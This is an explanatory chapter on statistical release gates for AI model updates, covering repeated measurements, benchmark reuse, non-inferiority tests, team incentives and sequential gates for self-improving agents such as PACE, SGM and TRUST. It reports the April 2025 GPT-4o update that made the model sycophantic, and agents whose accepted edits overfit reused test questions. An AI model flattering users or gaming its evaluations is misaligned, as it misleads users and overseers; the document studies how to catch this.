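A company can avoid most of these choices by merging changes on fixed dates and running the tests between those dates. Abbasi and colleagues report that companies already ship their test results in monthly or quarterly batches. Fixed dates keep the baseline from changing during a test, and each merge is a natural time to test the combined release.

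### Measuring the same users again

The gambler's bet is fair because she places it before the coin toss that decides which prompt a user gets. When a user assigned on Monday returns on Tuesday, there is no new toss. If the new prompt happened to get more of the enthusiastic users on Monday, it will probably do well on Tuesday too, and anyone with Monday's data can predict this. A gambler who bets again on each visit can therefore win repeatedly because of the same chance assignment.

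Suppose 1,000 users per group join on the first day, return every day, and respond the same way each time. After ten days the dashboard shows 10,000 observations per group, but they contain no more information than the first 1,000. If the platform treats them as independent, it will underestimate the standard error by a factor of √10. The mixture test from the earlier example requires a z-score of 3.44 at this sample size. A prompt with no effect has about a 28% chance of exceeding that on day 10, although the test is supposed to limit false positives to 5% over the whole experiment. Even if the correlation between any two days were only 0.5, the chance would be about 14%.

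Calculating one total per user gives the right standard error for a single look, but the sequential thresholds can still be wrong. Group-sequential thresholds depend on a known correlation between looks, and that correlation changes when each look adds new measurements of existing users as well as new users. Spotify's engineers called this the "peeking problem 2.0" in 2023. It affects metrics that keep growing while a user stays in the test, such as total minutes of listening. Meta's adjustment for correlated days deals with a similar problem in a group-sequential plan.

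The simplest solution is to count each user once after a fixed period, as in Atlassian's test, but this delays the results. With a seven-day period and 1,000 new users per group each day, only 4,000 of the 10,000 users in each group count by the end of day 10. For effects that appear within one conversation, the team can instead randomly assign each conversation to the old or new prompt. Each bet is then fair again, as long as one conversation does not influence the next, but the team cannot learn what happens to people who use the new prompt for weeks.

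Stopping a test before late outcomes arrive creates a different problem. Suppose 10% of users subscribe within a month under either prompt, but 5% subscribe in the first week with the new prompt and 4% with the old one. A test that stops after a week finds a real difference in when people subscribe, which the team may mistake for a difference in how many subscribe. A sequential method cannot correct this, so the team has to wait for the outcome it cares about or show that an earlier one predicts it.

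### Reusing an offline test set

Before a live test, teams usually check a candidate on a fixed set of questions. Unlike an A/B test, which gets new users every day, this check reuses the same data, so it is no longer independent once earlier scores influence which candidates a team builds. Statisticians call this kind of reuse adaptive data analysis.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a team makes 100 models that answer at random. The best will score about 54%. The team can do better by keeping the models that scored above 50%, reversing every answer of those that scored below 50%, and taking a majority vote. The combined model will score about 60% on these questions and 50% on new ones. The team can do this using only the scores, without seeing the questions or the correct answers.

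Teams that share a model can do the same thing by accident. If each team keeps the small changes that raise the benchmark score, the model gradually adapts to those 1,000 questions. A new team that has never seen the benchmark then starts from a model that other teams have already fitted to it.

Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout in 2015 to make a test set last longer. It uses an open set of questions, which teams may study freely, and a hidden set, which only a program can read:

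1. A team submits a candidate, and the program scores it on both sets.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the open score, which tells the team almost nothing new about the hidden questions.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, the program returns the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the company needs new hidden questions.

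The program also adds noise to the threshold, so no answer depends much on any single question. A company can check many candidates this way, because mainly those that have overfitted the open set use up the hidden set's limited capacity for reliable checks. The method needs a large hidden set, and every team has to use the same program.

Benchmark scores also vary by chance because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In nine of those runs, the models' ranking differed from their overall ranking.

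A new sequential test is designed for leaderboards that people check after every run. An existing method treats the questions as a stream of independent items, much as an A/B test treats new users. In simulations with ten models and 100 questions, that method had a 0.6% chance of making at least one false claim when its assumptions held, against a target of 5%. The chance rose to 39% when results within groups of five questions were correlated, as in a long dialogue, to 57% when models had different strengths on different questions, and to 90% with both problems. The new test bets on whole groups of related questions, in proportion to their size, and made no false claims in any of these settings. On GSM8K, it could rank 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two runs.

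Adding questions to the benchmark changes what the average score measures, much as a merge changes the baseline of an A/B test. Gao and colleagues therefore reset every gambler to $1, run the models again on the new version, and give that version its own share of the error budget. The shares add up to at most 5%. In one simulation, the benchmark grew from 40 to 70 and then 100 questions, and each version got a third of the budget. The method lost power after each reset, but the extra questions eventually added more power than the resets had removed.

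The guarantee covers only luck in the models' answers to one fixed set of questions. It does not cover overfitting, because a model that has adapted to the benchmark really does score higher on it. If the method reuses stored results for the old models when a new one joins a leaderboard, the decision to add the new model must not depend on those results. Gao and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when an outside company releases the model, but a team that builds its next candidate by studying the leaderboard violates it.

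## Which mistake should a release gate guard against?

A release gate, the rule for deciding whether a tested change enters the shared model, can keep out a good change or let in a bad one. The null hypothesis determines which of these two mistakes a 5% false-positive rate limits. On a safety metric, letting in a harmful change is usually the worse mistake, so the team should have to show that its change is not much worse than the current model. This requirement is far harder to meet than a rule that blocks a change only if a test detects harm.

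### One safety metric, three null hypotheses

Suppose reviewers rate 95% of the current model's answers to questions about medicines as safe. A team compares it with a new model, using 5,000 answers from each. The standard error of the difference is about 0.44 percentage points, so a one-sided 5% test rejects the null only if the observed difference is at least 0.72 points from the null value. Before the test, the company set a non-inferiority margin of one point, meaning that a loss of one point or more is unacceptable.

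| Null hypothesis | The test rejects it if the new model scores | A false positive means |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | at least 0.72 points higher | claiming a safety gain that does not exist |
| No harm | at least 0.72 points lower | blocking a harmless change |
| Worse by at least one point | no more than 0.28 points lower | declaring a harmful change acceptably safe |

Suppose the new model scores 94.5%, half a point lower. None of the three tests rejects its null hypothesis. The 90% interval runs from about −1.2 to +0.2 points, so the data are compatible with both no harm and an unacceptable loss. A gate that tests for significant harm releases the new model, while a non-inferiority gate keeps the old one.

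*The Copy Ceiling* (2026) tested whether a system that feeds curated reference material to language models made their answers to unrelated questions worse. In the 40 comparisons where the system had wrongly added material, answers scored 0.23 lower on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.63 to +0.05. The interval includes zero, so the test detected no harm, but it also extends past the margin of 0.25, so the paper does not claim that the answers were equally good.

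With more data, a model can fail the test for harm and pass the non-inferiority test. If the medicines test had 25,000 answers per group and the same half-point loss, the interval would run from about −0.8 to −0.2. The new model would be significantly worse than the old one but still "non-inferior", which means only that the loss is smaller than the company's margin.

The next table shows how often two models would pass each kind of gate. The harmful model's true score is 93.5%, and the harmless model is exactly as safe as the current one.

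| | 500 answers per group | 5,000 answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful model passes a "no detected harm" gate | 73% | 6% |
| Harmful model passes a non-inferiority gate | 2% | 0.3% |
| Harmless model passes a "no detected harm" gate | 95% | 95% |
| Harmless model passes a non-inferiority gate | 18% | 74% |

A harmful model passes the "no detected harm" gate more easily when a team collects less data or controls false positives more strictly. If 40 teams share a 5% error budget equally, each tests for harm at the 0.125% level, and the harmful model's chance of passing with 5,000 answers rises from 6% to 42%. Always-valid tests for harm also need stronger evidence, so they miss more harm at a given sample size. To protect users, the company should apply these methods to the null hypothesis that the model is worse by at least one point. It then declares the model safe only after rejecting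 that hypothesis, and peeking cannot push the chance of declaring a harmful model safe above 5%.

### Several safety metrics at once

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a model with 32 separate scores, such as one for each language. The loss on one score was a tenth larger than the company allowed. A "no detected harm" gate that divided its 5% false-alarm rate among the 32 tests released the model in 99.7% of trials, and a non-inferiority gate released it in 2.6%. The gap is this wide partly because a loss so close to the limit is hard to detect. The first gate would detect larger losses more often.

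The non-inferiority gate tested each score at the full 5% level. This needs no correction for the number of tests, because a change that harms a metric must still pass that metric's test, which it does at most 5% of the time. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) also shows that no correction is needed.

Harmless changes fail more often as metrics are added. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 17% chance of passing them all. Raising its chance of passing each test to 97.5% would bring its chance of passing all eight to at least 80%, but this takes about 2.1 times as many users.

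Schultzberg and colleagues describe Spotify's release rules, which use all three null hypotheses in one experiment. A success metric, such as minutes of music played, has to improve. A guardrail metric, such as podcast minutes, must pass a non-inferiority test. Spotify separately tests for harm to these metrics and to others, such as the share of users whose app crashes.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure keeps the current model when the evidence is inconclusive, and a second attempt needs new data or a sequential plan fixed in advance. Inconclusive results can be common. They trained small neural networks to read handwritten digits and tested ten proposed updates with a tolerance of three points per digit. All ten failed because the test had only about 36 images of each digit. With so few images, their conservative test required a gain of about 38 points, which was impossible for a model already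 over 90% accurate. They calculate that, for two equally good models, reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 6,700 images per digit.

### How small losses add up

Suppose the company allows each release to score up to 0.5 points lower on the medicines score than the previous release. After twenty releases, the score could fall from 95% to 85%, tripling the share of unsafe answers, even if every test gave the correct result. This is most likely when teams are pursuing another goal, such as engagement, and each improvement makes the model slightly less safe.

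Zhang and colleagues suggest three remedies but do not test them: comparing every release with one fixed reference model, limiting the total loss across releases, or dividing the company's error budget among all attempts. Dividing the error budget limits the chance that any release breaks its margin, but unlike the other two remedies, it does nothing about losses within the margin.

The table shows these remedies applied to twenty releases. The sample sizes give 80% power if the candidate is exactly as good as the model it is compared with. The last column assumes that the tests are independent and that every candidate is exactly at its margin.

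| Rule | Margin per release | Answers per group | Total loss allowed | Chance of at least one wrong release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the previous release | 0.5 points | 23,500 | 10 points | 64% |
| The same, with an error budget of 5% | 0.5 points | 50,600 | 10 points | at most 5% |
| Limit the total loss to one point, in equal shares | 0.05 points | 2.3 million | 1 point | 64% |
| Compare with a fixed reference | 1 point | 5,900 | 1 point | 64% |
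| Fixed reference and an error budget of 5% | 1 point | 12,600 | 1 point | at most 5% |

Dividing a small total tolerance equally is impractical here, because a margin one-tenth as wide needs 100 times as much data. Using a fixed reference needs much less data, at least at first. But once the current model is half a point below the reference, an equally good successor has only half a point of the margin left, and the test needs 23,500 answers per group to pass it with the same power.

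The company also has to keep the reference model running, or at least save its answers to a test set that is still current. A fixed reference allows a large drop after the model has improved. If the current model has reached 97%, a candidate at 94.5% is still within one point of the original 95%. Testing each candidate against both the reference and the current model prevents this.

Zhang and colleagues advise setting margins by how much a loss would matter in practice, not by how uncertain the results are. If the assistant answers a million questions about medicines a week, a margin of one percentage point allows nearly 10,000 more unsafe answers each week. A company that finds this unacceptable needs a smaller margin, which requires a larger test.

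### The GPT-4o update

A release gate can guard only against harms that someone measures. Before OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model more flattering, it ran A/B tests on a small number of users. Such tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. According to OpenAI, the users seemed to like the new model, and offline evaluations generally looked good.

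Some expert testers had found the model slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company later said it had made "the wrong call" in trusting the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

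Users may well have preferred the new model, as the A/B tests indicated. But nobody had tested whether it was more sycophantic than the last one by at least a stated margin, so the gate could not rule this out. The launch process was in effect a "no detected harm" gate that had no measure of sycophancy.

OpenAI then said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, gave hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to announce subtle updates and list their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback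 and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

These changes make OpenAI more likely to notice harm, and they allow weak evidence of harm to outweigh good metrics. A non-inferiority rule would go further by requiring evidence that a new model is not much more sycophantic than the old one.

### The case for a looser gate

Some experimenters think companies already worry too much about false positives. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024) argue that if launching costs nothing, a company that wants to raise a metric should launch any change with a positive expected effect. A useless change then does no damage, and most harmful changes that pass do little.

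Suppose the true effects of new prompts on the thumbs-up rate follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.1 points and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With 10,000 users per group, the standard error is about 0.42 points. The expected effect of a tested prompt is positive if its z-score is above 0.1 × 0.42/0.5², or about 0.17, which is a one-sided p-value of 0.43. The table compares this threshold with the usual 5%:

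| Per 100 tested prompts | Launch if p is at most 0.43 | Launch if p is at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts launched | 40 | 11 |
| Launched prompts that lower the thumbs-up rate | 10 | 0.7 |
| Total gain, if effects add up | 10.7 points | 6.1 points |

Teams using the looser rule launch many more harmful prompts but still gain about 75% more overall. Using effect sizes similar to those at Netflix, Sudijono and colleagues found cases where the 5% rule would miss nearly 80% of the possible gains. For one Netflix programme, they calculated that the 5% rule would be best only if a loss mattered about 60 times as much as an equal gain, or if each launch required roughly a year's work by several engineers.

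Sudijono and colleagues also recommend testing many more ideas, with fewer users each. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) finds that a company should try many ideas in small tests if most of its gains come from rare, very large successes, and run a few large tests if most come from typical ideas. Sudijono and colleagues find that many small tests can be best even when huge successes are not unusually common.

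A common objection is that teams will build later work on false discoveries. Sudijono and colleagues reply that a company can launch changes on weak evidence but invest further only in ideas that pass a stricter test. They acknowledge that there is little research on how false positives affect later innovation. Their approach works better for a website than for a shared AI model, where other teams must build on every accepted change.

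The argument is strongest when the null hypothesis is "no improvement". A company could accept the argument for the thumbs-up rate and still require a 5% non-inferiority test on safety.

### When a launch is hard to reverse

Launching on weak evidence makes sense when mistakes are easy to notice and undo. The GPT-4o update was such a case in some respects. OpenAI finished the launch on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

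But restoring the earlier model does not undo the conversations people have already had with the faulty one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI writes that many had started using it for deeply personal advice. The quick reversal also depended on the flattery being obvious. Nobody would notice a half-point drop in safe answers about medicines without measuring it, so a company that relies on reversing mistakes has to keep measuring after launch.

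Other teams' work can also make a change hard to remove. Reverting a prompt takes minutes if nobody has built on it. If a training change proves harmful after three other teams have trained on top of it, the company may have to train a new model without it and repeat those teams' tests. Conversations with the faulty model may also already be in the next model's training data, as they would be in Meta's CharacterFlywheel programme. The gate could therefore be looser for prompts than for training changes, as long as the prompts pass the same safety test.

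### Teams that gain from launches

A gate also affects which changes teams submit. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard arrangement in which companies judge engineers partly by how many features they launch. An engineer may then benefit from testing a feature she believes is useless, because it might pass by luck.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with drug trials. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, in trials with 80% power, 56% of approved drugs would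 be ineffective.

A false-positive rate deters such trials only if it is below the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, which is 1% in the billion-dollar case. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) credits this way of setting the threshold to the economist Aleksey Tetenov. The same reasoning applies to A/B tests. If AI tools cut the effort of preparing a test from 40 hours to one and the reward for a launch stays the same, the false-positive rate has to be 40 times lower to deter the same team.

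Bates and colleagues propose rewarding testers according to the evidence instead. The tester pays for the trial, and its reward can be at most that cost multiplied by an e-value. An e-value averages at most 1 when the null is true, so a tester with a useless product cannot profit on average. They also prove that any contract with this property must pay a multiple of an e-value. Inside a company, teams could stake test traffic instead of money. A team that staked 10,000 users from its allowance and finished with an e-value of 7.5 would receive 75,000 users for future tests.

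*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to testers who decide when to stop. If payment comes at the end, a useless proposal cannot profit under any stopping rule if and only if the reward is a multiple of an e-process. If the approver pays along the way and cannot take the money back, it can pay at milestones. For a stake of 1, it could pay 1 when the gambler first reaches $4, another 5 at $20 and another 50 at $100. The chances of a useless proposal reaching these amounts are at most 1/4, 1/20 and 1/100, so the expected payment is at most 1/4 + 5/20 + 50/100 = 1.

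These contracts discourage people who know that their proposals are useless, but a team that sincerely overrates its idea will still enter. The choice of null also matters. If the contract rewards evidence against "no improvement" in the thumbs-up rate, a team can earn a large reward for a model that flatters users.

Employees also can't cover the cost of a harmful launch, which limits what a company can do with contracts. Liu and colleagues show that paying engineers a share of a feature's long-term value may not deter bad tests, because the engineers get their full share of the gains but bear only part of their share of the losses. In their model, a fixed launch bonus is sometimes the best contract, as long as it is too small to make testing weak features worthwhile.

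A company can also change how it scores results. Kessler (2026) argues in *Rewarding Noise* that crediting teams with the raw estimated effect encourages many small, noisy tests, because noise occasionally produces large estimates. The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average effect of past changes, with more shrinkage for noisier tests. Suppose the average is zero and true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A measured gain of one point then counts as 0.58 points in a test with 10,000 users per group, but only 0.12 points in a test with 1,000.

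One part of Amazon's business switched to this kind of scoring in 2024. Compared with the same five months a year earlier, the number of tests fell by about 15%, their standard errors fell by over 30%, and launches fell by more than half. Kessler nevertheless estimates, from a model of the program rather than a direct measurement, that the value of testing rose by about 60%. Amazon changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the scoring may not be the only cause of these changes. In another part of Amazon that kept the old scoring, test precision hardly changed and the number of tests went up.

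These results seem to contradict the advice to run many small tests because the two rest on different assumptions. Sudijono and colleagues assume that a company can test more ideas of the same quality, whereas in Kessler's model teams respond to the scoring by choosing different ideas. Many small tests may still be worthwhile if the company doesn't reward teams for luck. *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (Soumalias, Mudd and Zaidi, 2026) suggests shrinkage or splitting the sample. For example, the company could use results from half the users to decide whether to launch a change, and results from the other half to determine the team's credit.

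Strict and expensive tests can also discourage good proposals. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) propose that a regulator refund part of the cost of trials that lead to approval. In simulations based on antibiotic development, their sequential, subsidised procedure increased the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials. A company could similarly return test traffic to teams whose changes pass, which would make a strict safety gate less discouraging to teams with good but uncertain ideas.

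## What happened when sequential tests were used to accept AI updates?

Since late 2025, researchers have experimented with AI systems that propose edits to themselves, such as a new line in the system prompt, and keep only the edits that pass a statistical test. These tests accepted far fewer useless edits than the usual rule, which keeps any edit that raises the score, but the two approaches often produced about equally good systems. None of the experiments involved several independent teams or live users.

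### How one self-improving system resembles many teams

Suppose an AI agent proposes 200 edits to its prompt and scores each one on the same 40 questions. Each accepted edit becomes part of the version the next edit must beat, just as one team's accepted change becomes the control for the next team. With so many tests on so little data, some useless edits will look good by luck.

The usual rule, often called greedy acceptance, is to accept any update that scores higher than the current version. It offers almost no protection against useless updates, because when scores are noisy, an edit with no effect scores higher nearly half the time. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured the problem for ordinary prediction models. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. Among those that had raised the validation score by half a point or less,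 the share was 38% to 64%.

These experiments resemble testing at a company except in who makes the decisions. One program makes all the proposals, applies one stopping rule and logs every test, including the failures. Company teams may choose their own end dates, drop failed tests without reporting them and compete for launches. The experiments can therefore show how well a gate works with many tests and reused data, but not how well it works when many teams make the decisions.

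### PACE: a 5% limit for each proposal

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applied the gambler's test to single edits. Its gate runs the old and new prompts on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, the gambler bets half her money on the new prompt. A win multiplies her money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The gate accepts the edit if she reaches $20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

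Eight straight wins are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6, but with one loss she needs ten wins. The new prompt must therefore lead by at least eight questions, or 20% of the set, in one pass through 40 questions. With a stake this large, she also loses money in the long run unless the new prompt wins more than 63% of the deciding questions.

The agents were small Qwen2.5 language models that solved school mathematics problems. Each gate based its decisions on 40 development questions, and ZayxShawn checked every decision on 120 separate audit questions. In the controlled experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the one large improvement available. The table gives averages over five runs per model.

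| Model | Rule | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits that did not help | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| | Paired test, fixed sample | 1 | 0% | 57 points |
| | PACE | 1 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion parameters | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| | Paired test, fixed sample | 1 | 0% | 74 points |
| | PACE | 1 | 0% | 74 points |

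PACE found the planted improvement every time and accepted nothing else. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size did the same, so the experiment gives stronger evidence for testing updates than for testing them sequentially. Stopping early let PACE score about 18% fewer questions than the greedy rule with the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Improvements of 57 or 74 points are also easy to find. ZayxShawn also planted a milder instruction that lowered performance by about 18 points. PACE recovered 14 of those points and the greedy rule recovered all 18, although 17% of the edits the greedy rule accepted did not help.

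In a second experiment, no real improvement was available and the agents' answers varied randomly, as they usually do in deployed products. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% did not help, and the smallest agent lost about five points of accuracy. PACE accepted one edit across three runs with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. Both edits appear to have been useless, so PACE's record of no false acceptances applies only to the controlled experiment.

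PACE limits the chance of accepting each useless edit to 5%, so 200 useless edits could still produce ten false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn tried an online FDR correction but rejected it as too conservative. At the 1% level, the correction missed the planted improvement entirely, although in the second experiment it was the only gate that accepted no edits with any model.

### SGM: a 5% limit for the whole run

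*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a much stricter guarantee. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The paper's version, SGM, replaces the proof with a statistical test and limits the chance of accepting even one useless change during the whole run to 5%. One of its schedules uses the same falling weights as the earlier e-LOND example, but accepting a change never raises the level for later tests, so the tenth test always has a level of 0.045%. Proposals that fail a preliminary screen do not use up a test.

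Wu and colleagues compared this schedule with a gate that tests every proposal at 5%. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds in each of four settings, with a mixture of helpful, useless and harmful proposals. The per-proposal gate made at least one false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, while SGM did so in 0.15% to 0.2%. In theory the per-proposal gate could have done much worse over 40 rounds, but short betting tests have error rates far below their allowed limit.

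At least 98.7% of SGM's advantage came from rejecting changes that had no effect. Both gates very rarely accepted harmful changes. SGM also used more data and finished with a lower score in all four settings, because it rejected more of the helpful changes. For one small improvement, the test's power was 29% at the 5% significance level but less than 5% at the significance level used for the tenth test.

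This loss of power gets worse in long programmes. Wu and colleagues prove that if the levels shrink this way and the evidence a single test can provide has a fixed limit, the system will accept only a finite number of changes, so it needs larger and larger tests to keep improving.

They also tried SGM on a real image classifier. It accepted a learning-rate change that raised accuracy by about 12 points, then rejected a second change that made almost no difference. A per-proposal test would have rejected the second change too, and two decisions are too few to estimate an error rate.

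*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds SGM's gate into a larger system that logs every decision against one error budget. Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding runs because it took too long, so those runs do not show how well it works. The paper also leaves open whether the guarantees hold when a system generates the data and tests used to judge it.

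### TRUST: a limit on the share of bad updates

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a gate that is less strict than SGM but still covers the whole run. TRUST limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true score by at least a stated tolerance. This rate is the FDR for a series of non-inferiority tests. In the main experiments, the tolerance was ten points, the limit was 30% and each run had 30 rounds.

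The budget rule has two parts:

- **Level of the test:** a fraction of the remaining budget × (acceptances so far + 1)
- **Cost to the budget:** the level divided by (acceptances so far + 1)

By default, each round gets an equal share of the budget, here one percentage point. The level is then 1% before any acceptance and 4% after three, exactly as in e-LOND with equal weights. TRUST also has a language model read the proposal and the history and raise or lower that round's share. The guarantee does not depend on how well the model sets the share, because TRUST fixes the level before collecting the results. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with these adjustments and 43.8% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

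| | PACE | SGM | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the gate limits | Chance of accepting each useless edit | Chance of accepting any useless edit in the run | Share of accepted edits that lose at least ten points |
| Limit | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Level of the tenth test, nothing accepted yet | 5% | 0.045% | 1% |
| Level of the tenth test, three edits accepted | 5% | 0.045% | 4% |

Gao and colleagues compared the gates on agents that could edit their own prompts, memory and workflow. They used two language models and three benchmarks, which covered questions about texts and programming problems, with five runs for each of the six combinations. Averaging over the combinations gives these results:

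| Gate | Gain in score | Accepted updates that did not help | Helpful updates accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% |
| SGM (Hoeffding test) | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% |
| SGM (Bernstein test) | 0 points | None accepted | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST cut the share of useless updates from 45.59% to 2.78%. PACE's share was lower, at 1.1%, but the difference is tiny. The reported standard errors imply that PACE accepted useless updates in one of its 30 runs, and TRUST in two.

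TRUST gained more than PACE in all six combinations, but this does not show whether run-level control is better than a separate limit for each proposal, because the two gates also test different null hypotheses. PACE requires evidence that an update helps, whereas TRUST requires only evidence that it does not lose ten points. PACE would probably accept more updates if it had the same tolerance.

SGM's poor result has a similar complication, because the versions compared here used Hoeffding and Bernstein tests. These tests are valid for any scores within a known range but need a lot of data. Even with all 200 validation questions, a Hoeffding test at the 2.5% level requires an observed gain of about 19 points. The betting test that Wu and colleagues used in their simulations might have accepted more updates.

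The greedy rule ended only about one point behind TRUST on average, and ahead of it in two of the six combinations. It accepted many useless updates, but also half of the helpful ones, which supports Sudijono and colleagues' case for looser gates. However, at their worst point, greedy runs fell an average of 5 points below their earlier best score, compared with 0.05 points for TRUST. Such a drop matters if people use the product throughout the run, even if the score later recovers.

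### What if proposals learn from the test questions?

The proposer sees feedback from earlier rounds, so later updates may overfit the validation questions. TRUST therefore requires a better result on questions it has used before. With the main settings, its guarantee depends on the assumption that an update whose true loss is ten points or more will still show an average loss of at least eight points on those questions.

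A running system cannot check this assumption, because measuring the update's true effect requires new questions, and with enough of them the correction would be unnecessary. Two points may also be too little. In the earlier example with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a team that used only scores could build a model that appeared ten points better than it was.

Gao and colleagues say they do not fully model reuse and cannot find the right allowance from data. In one set of trials, the share of useless accepted updates was 23% with no allowance, 10% with the standard allowance, and zero with three times the standard allowance. But a larger allowance makes the gate reject more updates of every kind, so this trend does not show which allowance is correct.

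*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by restricting the information the proposer receives. Its gate, REUSE, hides the test scores and reports only which proposal it accepted, if any. The test questions can then influence later proposals only through the list of past decisions. For any particular list, the next proposals would be the same whatever the test questions were, so an ordinary test of them is valid. REUSE divides its error budget among all the lists that could occur.

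With eight proposals per round, the first nine rounds can produce 2,304 such lists with exactly two acceptances. If the whole budget is 5%, each proposal in the tenth round then gets an error allowance of about 1 in 500 million. This is less demanding than it sounds, because a z-score of about 5.9 is enough, compared with 1.64 for a single one-sided test at 5%.

To test the gate, Sun and colleagues had a language model propose changes to a program that classifies forest types. Each run had 200 rounds and reused one test set throughout. They judged the accepted changes on 50,000 other examples. The table combines 30 runs for each test-set size, and its first two columns are for 2,000 test examples:

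| Gate | Accepted per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Final gain, 2,000 test examples | Final gain, 10,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.0 | 75 | 7.0 points | 7.2 points |
| Paired test at 5% per proposal | 6.4 | 4 | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Bonferroni | 1.3 | 0 | 2.4 points | 6.9 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.0 points | 7.2 points |

REUSE made no false acceptances and gained as much as the greedy rule. It also did better than Bonferroni with the smaller test set, even though REUSE's formula is stricter after the first few rounds when both have a 5% budget and eight proposals per round. This lead may partly reflect which proposals each gate received. With 10,000 examples, even the simple paired test did as well as REUSE, although the paired test has no guarantee for reused data.

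A company could use this method with many teams, but it would have to hide their scores on the shared test set and tell them only which changes had entered the model. The teams could still study their failures on separate development data, as the language model did here.

### SOLD: three verdicts from a few human labels

A gate needs someone to mark the answers, and if there is no answer key, that usually means paying people. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, reduce this cost with a method called SOLD. An AI judge first predicts, for every prompt in a fixed pool, whether the old or the new version answered correctly. People then label a random selection of prompts, one at a time, until the evidence supports one of three verdicts:

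- **Improved:** accuracy rose by more than a chosen tolerance.
- **Worsened:** accuracy fell by more than the tolerance.
- **Negligible:** the change was within the tolerance.

Four gamblers bet on the same labels. One tries to show an improvement and another a decline. The third tries to rule out a large gain and the fourth a large loss, and both must succeed to show that the change is negligible. Each gambler must reach $40 instead of $20, which keeps the chance of a wrong verdict at or below 5% whenever the labelling stops.

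Each human label corrects the judge's average prediction. SOLD gives more weight to corrections from prompts that people rarely check, so the judge's errors cancel out on average. An inaccurate judge therefore slows the test but doesn't invalidate it.

Checking prompts less often when the judge is confident can waste labels. Suppose the judge is 99% sure that only the new version is right, and people check such prompts at a tenth of the normal rate. If a label showed that only the old version was right, the correction would be about −20 instead of −2. The gambler must be able to survive that result, so she has to make all her bets about ten times smaller, even if it never occurs. SOLD avoids this by checking prompts more often when a mistake by the judge would cause a larger loss.

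In simulations, random labelling needed on average 2.45 times as many labels as SOLD without the judge, and 1.16 times as many with the judge's help. Zhou and colleagues also replayed real model updates using existing marks. Random labelling without a judge needed 2.4 times as many labels as SOLD on a collection of human-marked answers, and 5.4 times as many on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. No method reached a wrong verdict in the 28,800 replays. SOLD saved more labels on MMLU-Pro, where the judge was a strong model, Claude Opus 5.5. In the simulations, the saving grew with the judge's accuracy.

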